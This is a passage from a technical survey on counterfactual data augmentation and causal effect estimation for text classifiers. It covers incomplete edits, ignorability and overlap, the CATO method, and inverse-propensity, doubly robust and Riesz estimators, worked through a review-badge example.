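Now an editor makes a flipped revision of every example by moving R from around Yμ_R to around −Yμ_R, without touching Z. The editor doesn't need to know what Z is to do this. The originals contribute μ_Z to the covariance between Z and the label, and the revisions contribute −μ_Z, so the two cancel. The covariance between Z and R cancels in the same way. Least squares then gives Z a weight of zero and R a weight of μ_R/2, which is the best linear rule that ignores Z.

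Problems arise when the editor changes only some of the relevant features R, called R₁, and leaves the rest, R₂, unchanged. R₂ then appears equally often with both labels, as Z does, and its covariances with the label and with R₁ also cancel to zero. The model therefore gives no weight to R₂ or Z and uses only R₁, with weight μ₁/(1 + a), where μ₁ is the part of μ_R that belongs to R₁ and a = ‖μ₁‖² is the share of the relevant signal that the edits cover.

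Joshi and He measure error on data where Z is unrelated to the label, as the average squared difference from the output of the best rule that ignores Z. The error is 1/6 without revisions and (1 − a)/(2(1 + a)) with incomplete ones, so incomplete revisions are worse than none when a is below 1/2. Joshi and He give a higher threshold, about 0.77, because their calculation omits the covariance between R₁ and R₂.

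Classification accuracy in the same model shows what is at stake:

| Training data | Z as in training | Z unrelated to label | Z reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revisions | 92% | 76% | 50% |
| Revisions that change all of R | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Revisions covering 3/4 of the signal | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Revisions covering 1/4 of the signal | 69% | 69% | 69% |

Even the narrowest revisions protect against a reversal of Z, but they also make the model stop using relevant features that would have helped it everywhere.

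The earlier *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020), by Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, defends the method with a different linear model. In this model, a relevant feature causes the label, and a spurious feature shares a common cause with the relevant one. Least squares gives the spurious feature no weight if the relevant feature is observed exactly. If the relevant feature is measured with noise, the spurious feature gets some weight because it helps to estimate the relevant feature's true value. When every coefficient and variance is 1 and the added noise has variance s, the weights are 3/(3 + 2s) on the relevant feature and s/(3 + 2s) on the spurious one, or 0.6 and 0.2 when s = 1. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues argue that a neural network's imperfect reading of a text acts like this noise. Giving the relevant feature both values while leaving the rest of the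 text unchanged breaks the link between the spurious feature and the label, so the spurious feature loses its weight even if the noise remains.

This account predicts that the words people edit matter more on new kinds of data than the words they leave alone. To test it, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues replaced words in the training reviews with random ones. Replacing the edited words lowered a linear classifier's accuracy by about 11 points on film reviews and 29 on Yelp reviews. Replacing the unedited words lowered it by about 10 points on film reviews but raised it by 1.5 on Yelp. Words that automatic methods had picked out as important to a classifier didn't show this pattern. For BERT, replacing the unedited words also lowered accuracy on Yelp, by 13.6 points, but replacing the edited words lowered it more, by 31.4.

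The evidence supports the claim that editors find relevant words, but not that they find all of them. The model has only one relevant feature, so incomplete edits cannot arise in it. Joshi and He therefore present their analysis as a complement to this one.

The practical solution is to vary the edits more. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a language model to make larger, looser changes to reviews. In some settings, the resulting examples trained better sentiment classifiers than hand-made revisions did. Looser editing helps with coverage, but it also gives the editor more room to change things that should stay the same.

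### How the editor's habits become a new shortcut

Adding flipped revisions removes an association from the combined data, but the association remains within the originals and, in reverse, within the revisions. In the badge example, 74% of the original reviews with a badge are positive, compared with 26% of the revised ones. A model that can recognise revised text can therefore still use the badge, treating it as a sign of a positive review in originals and a negative one in revisions. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton tested whether revised text is recognisable by training BERT to tell original reviews from revised ones. It was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the inference data, it scored 64.8% on revised premises and 69.7% on revised hypotheses, about the same as always guessing the more common class (66.7%). The result for reviews shows that a sentiment classifier could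 exploit the difference between originals and revisions, but not whether theirs did.

Román Jaimes's pipeline allows a simpler shortcut. Its revisions are always entailments or contradictions, so a model that detects any trace of the rewriter's style can rule out the third label, neutral. Making some revisions neutral would remove this shortcut.

Language models can leave strong clues to the label in the examples they write. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave three models the instructions that SNLI's crowd workers had received. A classifier that saw only the hypotheses labelled 86% to 96% of the models' examples correctly, compared with 72% for SNLI. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in about 134,000 training examples, mostly in contradictions. These models were from 2023 and wrote hypotheses from scratch,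 whereas making a small edit leaves less room for stock phrases.

Label-preserving edits can also introduce unintended changes. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o corrects spelling mistakes even when told to change nothing else. They added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change whether each review began with a vowel. A reward model gave one misspelt review −7.6 and its rewrite −5.6. The corrected spelling caused the increase, but someone comparing the two scores would conclude that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points. A penalty on this pair would train the model to ignore typos as well as the opening letter.

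One remedy is to rewrite both members of the pair. GPT-4o changes the feature and then changes it back, and the method compares the two rewrites. Both have correct spelling, and in this example both scored −5.6. Across the experiment, the estimated effect of the opening vowel stayed near zero however many typos the reviews contained, while the estimate from single rewrites moved further from zero.

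The method gives the right average under two conditions. The rewriter's side changes must not depend on the direction of the edit, and their effect on the score must add to the effect of everything else. The first condition fails if, for example, the rewriter lengthens a review when making it positive and shortens it when making it negative. Even when both conditions hold, the side changes cancel only on average, so the two texts in a pair may still differ in wording unrelated to Z. This matters more for a penalty applied to each pair than for an estimate averaged over thousands of pairs. The original texts still belong in the ordinary training loss, because a model trained only on polished rewrites would get no training on typos.

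Using several editors makes it harder for a model to learn the habits of any one, and so does guiding the rewriter with matched real examples from auxiliary data M. But different language models share some habits. Proebsting and Poliak found that classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses did much better on hypotheses from the other language models than on those from SNLI. They also found that a classifier trained on SNLI did better on GPT-4's hypotheses (88%) than on SNLI's own (72%), so people and GPT-4 evidently share some giveaways too. Even so, mixing language models with human editors and rules is safer than mixing language models alone.

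Whether a person, a rule or a language model makes the edits, someone has to check that only Z changed. A judge like those in Román Jaimes's pipeline can confirm that an edit is small and the label is right, but an edit that also corrects a typo can pass both tests. A more direct check is to compare the two texts in each pair on length, spelling and other features that should have stayed the same. Another is to hide Z and train a classifier to tell edited texts from originals. Reber and colleagues add a check that doesn't require a list of features. If an edit changes only Z, reversing it should restore the original distribution of a model's scores. When they changed the sentiment of a set of chatbot responses and then changed it back, the scores didn't return to their original distribution.

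## The assumptions behind counterfactual data: strong ignorability and overlap

Deleting the badge from a film review shows what the text would have been without it, but not what label the annotators would then have given. Sometimes even the altered text is unavailable. For example, no simple edit produces the note that a different doctor would have written about a patient. The missing label or text has to be inferred from other cases, such as similar reviews without a badge or that doctor's notes on similar patients. Whether those cases are a fair substitute depends on three assumptions.

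### Ignorability, overlap and consistency

Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, defined strong ignorability for studies that compare two treatments. Here the treatment is the value of the suspected feature Z, either 0 or 1. V stands for the covariates, the other facts that a researcher has observed about each case. Strong ignorability combines two conditions:

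- Ignorability is (Y(0), Y(1)) ⊥ Z | V, where ⊥ means "is independent of". Among cases with the same covariates, the value of Z carries no information about the potential outcomes.
- Overlap is 0 < P(Z = 1 | V = v) < 1 for every v. Each kind of case has some chance of having the feature and some chance of lacking it.

The propensity score is the probability P(Z = 1 | V = v). Dorie, Hill and colleagues (2017) list other names for ignorability in *Automated versus do-it-yourself methods for causal inference*. Perhaps the clearest is "all confounders measured".

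Consistency is a separate assumption that if a case has Z = z, its observed label Y equals Y(z). It fails if Z has hidden versions. For example, if some badges read "editor's pick" and others "sponsored", Y(1) has no single meaning. Rosenbaum and Rubin also rule out interference, where one case's outcome depends on another's treatment. Interference could occur if annotators read reviews in batches and a badge on one review affected how they judged the next.

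A website that assigned each badge by coin toss would satisfy both conditions of strong ignorability, because the toss has nothing to do with the review and can land either way. Rosenbaum and Rubin remark that without randomisation, researchers usually don't know whether ignorability holds.

The assumption has two uses in training against shortcuts. The first is to estimate the effect of Z on the label, which requires Y(z) ⊥ Z | V. The second is to estimate what the input would have been had Z been different, with the text itself as the outcome. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) does this for clinical notes. The suspected feature is C, the caregiver who wrote the note, and X(c) is the note that caregiver c would have written about the same patient. Hospitals send patients with certain conditions to certain caregivers,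 so a classifier can learn to diagnose from writing style. The method requires X(c) ⊥ C | M, where M is auxiliary data such as medications, laboratory results and vital signs. This means that, among patients with the same M, which caregiver wrote the note must be unrelated to what each caregiver would have written.

### The adjustment formula

The three assumptions together express the average of Y(z) in terms of observed data.

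1. E[Y(z)] = Σᵥ E[Y(z) | V = v] P(V = v). The overall average is the average within each group of cases with the same covariates, weighted by the size of the group. This is true of any variable.
2. E[Y(z)] = Σᵥ E[Y(z) | Z = z, V = v] P(V = v). By ignorability, the cases in a group that have Z = z share the group's average of Y(z). By overlap, every group contains such cases.
3. E[Y(z)] = Σᵥ E[Y | Z = z, V = v] P(V = v). By consistency, Y(z) is the observed label for these cases.

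The feature effect τ is the result for z = 1 minus the result for z = 0. The same steps for inputs give

P(X(c)) = Σₘ P(X | C = c, M = m) P(M = m).

This takes the notes caregiver c wrote about each kind of patient and weights them by how common that kind is among all patients, not just those c saw.

Feder, Wald and colleagues write their overlap condition as P(m) > 0, which requires only that each kind of patient exists. The formula requires P(C = c | M = m) > 0, meaning that caregiver c has some chance of writing about each kind of patient. If a hospital treats children but caregiver c never sees any, the condition as written holds, yet P(X | C = c, M = child) is undefined. Their later discussion of sampling from this distribution suggests that they intended the stronger condition.

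In the review data described earlier, the covariate A records whether a review praises the film. Among reviews that praise it, 360/450 = 0.8 of those with a badge are positive, as are 40/50 = 0.8 of those without. Among the others, 10/50 = 0.2 of those with a badge are positive, as are 90/450 = 0.2 of those without. Each group makes up half the data, so the formula gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 both with and without a badge, and the effect of the badge is correctly 0.

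Without A, all the reviews fall into a single group, and the formula returns the raw gap of 0.48. This estimate is wrong because ignorability no longer holds, but nothing in the calculation shows this. Of the reviews with a badge, 74% would be positive with or without it, compared with 26% of the reviews that have no badge.

A rough measurement of A doesn't help much. Suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time about whether a review praises the film, with or without a badge, and we use its guess in place of A in the formula. The estimated effect is then about 0.40. The comparison still mixes the badge with the praise, because among the reviews classified as praising the film, 97% of those with a badge really do, but only 31% of those without one do.

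### When the badge nearly always follows praise

Now suppose that the badge agrees with praise in 99% of reviews instead of 90%.

| Review | With badge | Without badge |
|---|---|---|
| Praises the film | 495 | 5 |
| Does not praise it | 5 | 495 |

Overlap still holds, and A is still the right covariate. But the formula compares reviews with and without a badge within each row, so it depends on the 10 reviews out of 1,000 where badge and praise disagree. The labels of the five praising reviews without a badge are used to estimate the labels all 500 praising reviews would have received without one. If one of those five labels changes, the estimate of τ changes by 0.1. The standard error, which measures the typical error due to chance, is about 0.13, compared with 0.04 when the badge agrees with praise 90% of the time. So an estimate of 0.2 would not be surprising, even though the true effect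 is zero.

If the badge always agreed with praise, the formula would require the positive rate for a group that contains no reviews, and more reviews of the same kind wouldn't help. A model of the labels could still estimate that rate, but as Dorie and colleagues point out, the answer would depend more heavily on the model's assumed form. Researchers often restore overlap by dropping the cases that have no counterpart, but the result then describes only the cases that remain.

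*Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes overlap from strict overlap, which keeps every propensity score between η and 1 − η for some fixed η above zero. The adjustment formula needs only overlap, but flexible estimators need strict overlap for their usual guarantees, because their lowest achievable variance contains terms divided by P(Z = 1 | V) and P(Z = 0 | V). In the review data η is 0.1, and in the 99% version it is 0.01.

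### Why text strains overlap

Adding covariates usually makes ignorability more believable, because measured confounders can be adjusted for. But it also makes Z easier to predict, which weakens overlap. D'Amour and colleagues show that as covariates accumulate, strict overlap requires their average values to be nearly the same in cases with and without the feature, unless the covariates are highly correlated with one another.

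Text has so many covariates that a few pages can nearly determine Z, even if each covariate predicts it only weakly. Suppose Z is 0 or 1 equally often, and each cue in the text matches it 60% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote of 25 cues then predicts Z correctly about 85% of the time, and a vote of 100 cues about 98% of the time.

Overlap is harder to satisfy when Z is itself a property of the text. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, consider whether a polite email gets a faster reply. The email's topic and writing level may affect both politeness and reply time, and nobody has a full list of such confounders. Using the entire text as the covariate avoids the need for a list, but it violates overlap because the text determines whether the email is polite, which makes every propensity score exactly 0 or 1.

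Gui and Veitch argue that this violation is only apparent, because adjustment doesn't require the whole text. They divide the text conceptually into a part that depends only on Z, a part that depends only on other properties such as topic, and a part that depends on both. The part that depends only on Z isn't a confounder and can be left out of the adjustment, so overlap has to hold only for what remains. They also assume that readers always perceive the property the writer intended.

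Gui and Veitch prove that it is enough to adjust for two numbers computed from each text: the expected outcome given the text and Z = 0, and the expected outcome given the text and Z = 1. A model has to estimate both numbers, but nobody has to separate the parts of the text by hand. The effect this adjustment recovers is narrower than τ, because it holds the mixed part of the text fixed and averages only over texts that have the feature.

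Some overlap violations are real, and leaving out redundant words can't fix them. Bansal and Sharma give the example of a text about a happy incident, where a word like "kill" has a probability close to zero. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) also distinguishes violations in the process that produced the data, which make the effect impossible to identify, from those that appear only because the analyst conditioned on the full text. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) adds a philosophical worry about propensity scores of 0 or 1, since it is hard to say what the counterfactual would mean for a case that could never have had the other value.

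It can be hard to tell which kind of violation a dataset has. *CausalSent* (2025) reports very little or no overlap in the long film reviews of the IMDB dataset. There may be some overlap in a language model's numerical representations of those reviews, but the paper concludes that this overlap can't be measured because the feature and the confounders aren't separate dimensions of the representations.

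### Hiding the words that define the feature

*The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) measures how badly learned representations can damage overlap. Let R be the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve when predicting Z from the representation. The paper proves that the share of documents with a propensity score between α and 1 − α is at most R/α. This holds because even the best classifier is wrong with probability at least α on each of these documents, so if they make up a share s of the data, R must be at least sα. For example, if a classifier predicts Z with 1% error, at most 10% of documents can have a propensity score between 0.1 and 0.9.

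Their remedy applies when a known list of words defines the feature. If Z is positive sentiment, they mask "loved" in "I loved this book!" and "hated" in "I hated this movie!" before the model learns its representation. The words "book" and "movie" remain, so the analyst can still adjust for product type. Neubrander and colleagues tested masking on about 13,500 Amazon reviews with simulated outcomes. The share of test documents with estimated propensity scores between 0.1 and 0.9 was 2% to 6% with Gui and Veitch's estimator and 87% to 98% with masking. Gui and Veitch's two-number summary should discard words that matter only for Z, but this result suggests that it often fails to when a network learns from unmasked text.

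Removing all information about Z from the representation removes the confounders too, because they predict Z by definition. In a separate simulation, Neubrander and colleagues erased all linear information about Z. Overlap became almost perfect, but the estimate had the same bias as one with no adjustment (0.110, compared with about 0.009 for masking).

The same trade-off arises when a language model writes the texts. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) describes altering one internal feature of a language model to vary the text it generates. This tends to disturb related features too, so the researchers adjust for the unwanted changes rather than treat the texts as true counterfactuals. Adjusting for a detailed representation of the text destroys overlap because the representation reveals Z, while a cruder one misses some of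 the changes. The researchers therefore subtract the part of the representation that Z predicts and adjust for the rest. Given the result of Neubrander and colleagues' erasure test, this seems safest when few of the unwanted changes correlate with Z.

### What the data can test

Overlap is partly testable. D'Amour and colleagues prove that, under strict overlap with bound η, no classifier can predict Z from the covariates with accuracy above 1 − η. An analyst can train a classifier to predict Z and check its accuracy on held-out cases. Accuracy of 99% rules out any η above 0.01. Low accuracy is less informative, because a better classifier might predict Z more accurately, and there can still be a small group in which Z never varies. If there are few enough covariates, it also helps to count the cases with each value of Z in each group, as in the table above.

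Ignorability cannot be tested from the data alone. Suppose a file records only badges and labels. Praise in the text might lead to both the badge and the positive label, with the badge itself having no effect. Or the annotators might ignore the text and label a review positive with probability 0.74 if it has a badge and 0.26 if it doesn't. Both processes can produce the same file, but the badge's effect τ is 0 in the first and 0.48 in the second. Telling them apart requires knowing how the website awards badges and how the annotators work.

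Choosing the covariates requires the same knowledge. Rosenbaum and Rubin use only measurements made before treatment. If a badge attracts readers and the analyst adjusts for the number of "helpful" votes a review later receives, the adjustment may remove part of the badge's effect or introduce a new bias. For clinical notes, M can include the patient's diagnosis, even though it is also the label, because the patient had the condition before anyone wrote the note.

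Even under strong ignorability, data can identify average responses but not individual ones. Koch and Imai (2026) explain in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* that the joint distribution of the potential outcomes remains unknown because we never observe both outcomes for the same case. They prove that the expected value of a loss is identifiable only if the loss is a sum of terms that each involve one potential outcome.

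In the review data, 80% of praising reviews are positive both with and without a badge, but the badge might still turn 20% of them from negative to positive and another 20% from positive to negative. The same is possible for the other reviews, so an average effect of zero is compatible with the badge changing between 0% and 40% of the labels. We can therefore use the formula to compute the target for matching an average effect, but we need knowledge of the task to establish that a feature never matters.

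### Writing a note as another caregiver would have

Feder, Wald and colleagues use these assumptions in a method called CATO (Causal-structure Driven Augmentations for Text OOD, or "out of distribution", Generalization). CATO rewrites each training note as other caregivers would have written it, keeps the label the same, and trains a classifier on all the versions.

They explain the role of M with a blood-pressure example. One caregiver mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records the reading, while a second rarely records it. The task is to predict how the first caregiver would have written the note for one of the second caregiver's patients. A model trained only on the first caregiver's notes may treat high readings as part of the style and insert a false one. If the model also receives the patient's vital signs, it can give the true figure. Overlap also matters, because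 if the first caregiver had never seen a patient with normal blood pressure, the model would have no example of how such a note should look.

CATO has two versions. In matched prompting, a program looks for notes by the desired caregiver about patients with similar auxiliary data, including the same label. It gives these notes to a language model as examples and asks the model to rewrite the original note in their style. Unlike an ordinary request to imitate someone, this uses matched examples, which differ from the original mainly in who wrote them.

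The other version uses difference-in-differences, a method that economists developed for comparing changes over time. It doesn't need to generate text, since it works on the vectors of numbers by which a language model represents each note. A hospital stay produces several notes, and the classifier uses the last one, the discharge summary. Let x_pre be the vector for an earlier note about the same patient. The constant-effect assumption is

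x(c) = x_pre + ρ(c, m),

so the change from the earlier note to a summary by caregiver c depends only on c and the auxiliary data m, which here include the author of the earlier note. To estimate the summary that c would have written for patient i, the method finds a patient j with the same m whose summary c did write, and computes x_pre,i + (x_j − x_pre,j).

Suppose patient j's value rose from 5 in the earlier note to 9 in caregiver c's summary. If patient i's earlier value was 3, the estimate is 3 + (9 − 5) = 7. Copying j's summary directly would have given 9, which includes the difference between the patients that was already present in their earlier notes. Subtracting the earlier note removes such lasting differences, but not differences in how the patients changed. If patient j developed an infection between the two notes and M doesn't record it, the infection's effect on the summary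 is counted as part of caregiver c's style.

Unlike ignorability, the quality of the generated notes can be partly checked. Feder, Wald and colleagues suggest comparing them with caregiver c's real notes on patients with the same auxiliary data, using a statistical test for whether two samples come from the same distribution. The comparison has to be made within each value of M, because a generator that gave every patient somebody else's note could match the real notes perfectly overall and still attach the wrong diagnoses.

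### Augmentation compared with reweighting

Reweighting is a simpler remedy that needs no counterfactuals. It gives each training example the weight w = P(y)P(c)/P(y, c), which makes the label y and the caregiver c independent in the weighted data. If there are two equally common labels and two equally common caregivers, and each caregiver is paired with a different label 99% of the time, a note that breaks the pattern gets a weight of 0.25/0.005 = 50, and one that follows it gets about 0.5. The few notes that break the pattern then dominate training, as the ten reviews did in the badge example.

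Feder, Wald and colleagues compare upper bounds on a model's error in a population where caregiver and label are unrelated. N is the number of original notes, and 1 − δ is the probability with which the bound holds:

- For reweighting, the bound is the weighted training error + √(2d₂ log(1/δ)/N) + d_∞ log(1/δ)/N.
- For augmentation, the bound is the error on the augmented data + √(log(1/δ)/N) + D + r.

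In the augmentation bound, D is the average distance between the distributions of generated and true notes, and r is a remainder. In the reweighting bound, d₂ measures the dependence between label and caregiver. The printed formula for d₂ has the ratio upside down and would never exceed 2 in the two-caregiver example. Reweighting depends instead on the average squared weight, which is 2.8 when label and caregiver agree 90% of the time and 25 when they agree 99% of the time. Apart from constants, this is the factor by which reweighting needs more notes to match the precision of augmentation with perfect counterfactuals.

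The error bound for augmentation includes two terms, D and r, that don't shrink as N grows. The main text defines r as the excess error of the best model for the augmented data, which is zero when the counterfactuals are perfect. The proof in the appendix instead uses a larger quantity, the sum of two error rates, which generally isn't zero. The comparison with reweighting still holds for perfect counterfactuals, because error on perfect counterfactual data directly estimates the error of interest, so no remainder term is needed. For imperfect counterfactuals, the bound is looser than it appears from the main text. Under either definition of r, augmentation should do better when data are scarce and the association is strong, and reweighting should catch up as data accumulate.

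### Results on reviews, clinical notes and corrupted counterfactuals

The restaurant experiment used matched prompting with GPT-4 on short reviews from the CEBaB dataset. A simple classifier predicted whether a review's overall rating was at least 3 out of 5, and the suspected feature was whether the review mentioned the food. Feder, Wald and colleagues selected reviews so that this feature had a correlation of 0.72 with the rating, then tested on data where the correlation was different.

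| Training | Rewrites added | Accuracy, original data | Accuracy, data with the spurious association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Reweighting | 0 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Naive augmentation | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Matching on ratings only | 926 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| CATO | 2,537 | 0.84 | 0.75 |

In naive augmentation, GPT-4 rewrote one review in the style of another chosen at random, and the results were worse than with no augmentation. Matching used the same language model, so this failure supports the case for matching. CATO's five-point lead over matching on ratings alone is less clear evidence, because CATO both chose examples that differed in whether they mentioned the food, as the theory recommends, and added nearly three times as many rewrites.

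Feder, Wald and colleagues tested the difference-in-differences version of CATO by training models on clinical notes from one Boston hospital and testing them on notes from other institutions. When the task was to find medical conditions in the notes, CATO raised precision (the share of reported findings that are correct) by more than 7 percentage points over ordinary training, and recall (the share of true findings that the model reports) by more than 8. It also beat reweighting and several other methods for handling changes in the data. It gave no such advantage on new notes from the original hospital, as one would expect if it removed a cue that was still useful there.

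The gain was smaller in detecting personal details left in the notes. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 66.9 for ordinary training, 70.0 for reweighting and 71.9 for CATO, and nearly all of the improvement was in precision. These tests show that the augmented models transfer better, but they don't isolate the reason, because hospitals differ in much more than their caregivers' style.

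Feder, Wald and colleagues isolated the effect of inaccurate counterfactuals in a simulation, where the true counterfactuals were known. Each example had 10 numbers that depended on the label and 300 that depended on an attribute with eight possible values. A correct counterfactual moved the 300 numbers from the average for one attribute value to the average for another, and a corrupted one moved them only part of the way. With 600 training examples and a strong association between the label and the attribute, augmentation still beat reweighting when the average move was only 20% of the correct distance.

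With more data, accuracy with corrupted counterfactuals levelled off while reweighting kept improving and eventually overtook augmentation at the 20% level, as the bounds predict. The best accuracy in that comparison was 0.849, from counterfactuals that moved 30% of the way with 1,999 examples. A classifier that saw only the 10 relevant numbers reached 0.934. The corrupted examples were incomplete but moved in the right direction. They didn't contain invented content correlated with the label, such as a false blood-pressure reading, which could teach a model a new shortcut.

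## Estimating how much a feature affects the label

Training a model to match a feature's real effect requires an estimate of that effect, τ. Four estimators are available, and each of the last three is meant to fix a fault in an earlier one. All four rely on strong ignorability. V again stands for the covariates, which for text usually means everything in the input apart from Z. A fitted function g(V, Z) estimates the expected label given V and Z. It is used only to estimate τ and is separate from the classifier f, which is trained with the penalty.

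### The direct estimate

The direct estimate averages the difference between two predictions for each case:

τ_direct = (1/n) Σ [g(Vᵢ, 1) − g(Vᵢ, 0)].

In the review data, a g that detects praise predicts 0.8 for praising reviews and 0.2 for the others, with or without a badge, so the estimate is correctly 0. But g is trained in the ordinary way, so it can learn the shortcut being studied. If g uses only the badge, it predicts 0.74 for reviews with a badge and 0.26 for reviews without one, and the estimate is 0.48, the same as the raw gap.

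The estimated effect can also be too small if the rest of the text nearly reveals Z, because a network can then take all its information from V and ignore Z. Gui and Veitch therefore give their network separate outputs for Z = 0 and Z = 1.

They also measured how inaccurate the direct estimate can be, using 10,685 Amazon reviews of music products with simulated outcomes and a true effect of either 1 or 0. Its average absolute bias ranged from 0.08 to 0.56 across eight settings, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect in at most 2% of simulations. The intervals were far too narrow because they were calculated as if the fitted g were exact, which is safe only if the error in g shrinks faster than 1/√n. Large language models fitted to a few thousand texts are unlikely to meet that condition.

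A related method replaces the fitted model with the most similar real example. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, took each sentence containing a given word, found the sentence with the closest context but without that word, and averaged the differences in labels. "It's refreshing to see a movie that" is positive and its match, with "rare" in place of "refreshing", is negative, which suggests that "refreshing" affects the label. "Under the direction of Spielberg" and "under the direction of Kevin" are both positive, which suggests that "Spielberg" doesn't. A close match may not exist, and poor matches bias the average, so Wang and Culotta used the average together with measures of match quality to train a second classifier that sorts words into spurious and genuine.

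### Weighting by inverse propensity

Weighting does without a model of the label. It needs the propensity score e(V) = P(Z = 1 | V), and multiplies each observed label by a weight:

τ_weighted = (1/n) Σ α(Vᵢ, Zᵢ) Yᵢ, where α(V, Z) = Z/e(V) − (1 − Z)/(1 − e(V)).

A review that had a 10% chance of getting a badge, and got one, counts ten times because it represents itself and nine similar reviews that did not get one. Reviews without a badge get negative weights. In the review data, the chance of getting a badge, called the propensity, is 0.9 for praising reviews and 0.1 for the others.

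| Review | Badge | Weight | Labelled positive | Weight × positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praises the film | yes | +1.11 | 360 | +400 |
| Praises the film | no | −10 | 40 | −400 |
| Does not praise it | yes | +10 | 10 | +100 |
| Does not praise it | no | −1.11 | 90 | −100 |

The last column sums to 0, so the estimated effect is 0.

The weighting makes the estimate unstable, because the 100 reviews in the two rare groups carry 90% of the total squared weight. The standard error is about 0.07. If badge and praise agree in 99% of reviews instead of 90%, the large weights become ±100 and the standard error rises to about 0.22.

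Those figures assume that the propensities are known. In practice a classifier has to estimate them, and small errors near 0 or 1 greatly distort the weights. Estimating a propensity of 1% as 0.5% doubles the weight from 100 to 200, while the same error of half a percentage point at 50% changes the weight by about 1%.

### The doubly robust correction

The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct estimate and uses the weights to correct it:

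τ_DR = τ_direct + (1/n) Σ α(Vᵢ, Zᵢ)(Yᵢ − g(Vᵢ, Zᵢ)).

Suppose g uses only the badge, so the direct estimate is 0.48. Among the 50 praising reviews without a badge, it predicts 13 positives, 27 fewer than the actual 40. It also predicts 27 too few among the praising reviews with a badge, and 27 too many in each of the other two groups. The weighted errors sum to 27 × 1.11 − 27 × 10 − 27 × 10 + 27 × 1.11 = −480, so the correction is −0.48 per review, which exactly cancels the bias in the direct estimate.

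The estimate is also unbiased when g is right, even if the weights are wrong, because g's errors average zero within each group. When both g and the weights are right, the standard error is about 0.04, compared with 0.07 from weighting alone, because the large weights multiply prediction errors rather than whole labels.

When α and g are both wrong, the bias is −E[(α − α₀)(g − g₀)], where α₀ and g₀ are the true functions. Chernozhukov, Newey and colleagues call this the mixed bias property in *RieszNet and ForestRiesz* (2021). Because the two errors multiply, the bias can shrink quickly even if each model improves fairly slowly with more data. If both errors fall faster than n^(−1/4), their product falls faster than 1/√n.

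That is no guarantee for any particular dataset. When g and the estimated propensities are both wrong, the doubly robust estimate can be worse than the estimate from weighting alone. For example, with the badge-only g and estimated propensities of 0.8 and 0.2 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, the doubly robust estimate is about 0.28, while weighting alone gives 0.19.

Gui and Veitch applied a version of this correction to the music reviews, computing propensities from their two-number summary of each text. The average absolute bias fell to between 0.002 and 0.114, and the 95% intervals contained the true effect in 57% to 87% of simulations, a large improvement but still short of 95%. They also applied the method to consumer complaints to a financial regulator. Polite complaints were 4 percentage points less likely than others to get a response within 15 days, but after adjustment for the rest of the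 text, politeness raised the chance by 20 points.

### Learning the weights without propensities

The Riesz estimator keeps the correction but learns α directly, without first estimating a propensity and dividing by it. Its name comes from the Riesz representation theorem. Given sufficient overlap, the theorem guarantees a function α₀ such that

E[h(V, 1) − h(V, 0)] = E[α₀(V, Z) h(V, Z)]

for every function h with a finite mean square. This α₀, the Riesz representer, is the same inverse-propensity weight as before. The theorem is useful because it leads to a training loss for α₀, which Bansal and Sharma derive in four steps, following Chernozhukov and colleagues:

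1. The best approximation α to the unknown α₀ minimises E[(α₀ − α)²].
2. Expanding the square gives E[α₀² − 2α₀α + α²].
3. The term α₀² doesn't depend on α, so minimising E[α² − 2α₀α] gives the same answer.
4. By the theorem, with α itself in the place of h, E[α₀α] = E[α(V, 1) − α(V, 0)]. The loss is therefore E[α(V, Z)² − 2(α(V, 1) − α(V, 0))].

The expression no longer contains the unknown α₀. It requires only the value of α on each input and on its counterfactual example, so we don't need propensities or labels.

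Minimizing this loss on the review data gives the right weights. Let the weight have size a in the two common groups and b in the two rare ones, with a plus sign for reviews that have a badge and a minus sign for those that don't. The loss is then 0.9a² + 0.1b² − 2(a + b). Setting its derivatives to zero gives a = 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 and b = 1/0.1 = 10, as in the table.

If both methods have the same answer, the advantage of the Riesz loss must come from which errors it penalizes. A classifier trained to predict Z is penalized little for estimating a probability of 0.5% instead of 1%, although the resulting weight is off by 100. The Riesz loss measures squared error in the weight itself, so it directly penalizes the mistakes that distort the effect estimate. With little data, training may produce weights that are too small, which adds some bias but reduces variance.

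Bansal and Sharma show the weights learned for online comments, with the word "kill" as the feature. Comments with "kill" got weights of about 1.7 to 1.9 when the rest of the text was also violent, and about 6.1 when it was not. Comments without it got about −4 in violent contexts and −0.6 to −0.8 in others. As in the badge example, the weights are largest in magnitude for unexpected combinations. The weights of −0.6 to −0.8 are only approximate, because a true inverse-propensity weight never lies between −1 and 1.

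In practice, one network learns both functions. Bansal and Sharma put two output layers on a single BERT model, one for α and one for g, and plug the results into the doubly robust formula on held-out data. Chernozhukov and colleagues justify sharing the network by proving that, to estimate the average effect, it is enough to predict the label from the value of α₀. Their loss also covers continuous features, for which the average slope of the expected label replaces the difference between two values. Newer work has made the approach easier to apply. *RieszBoost* (2025) learns the weights by gradient boosting, and *A Riesz Representer Perspective on Targeted Learning* (2026) provides an open-source package that automates much of the calculation.

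### A test with a known effect

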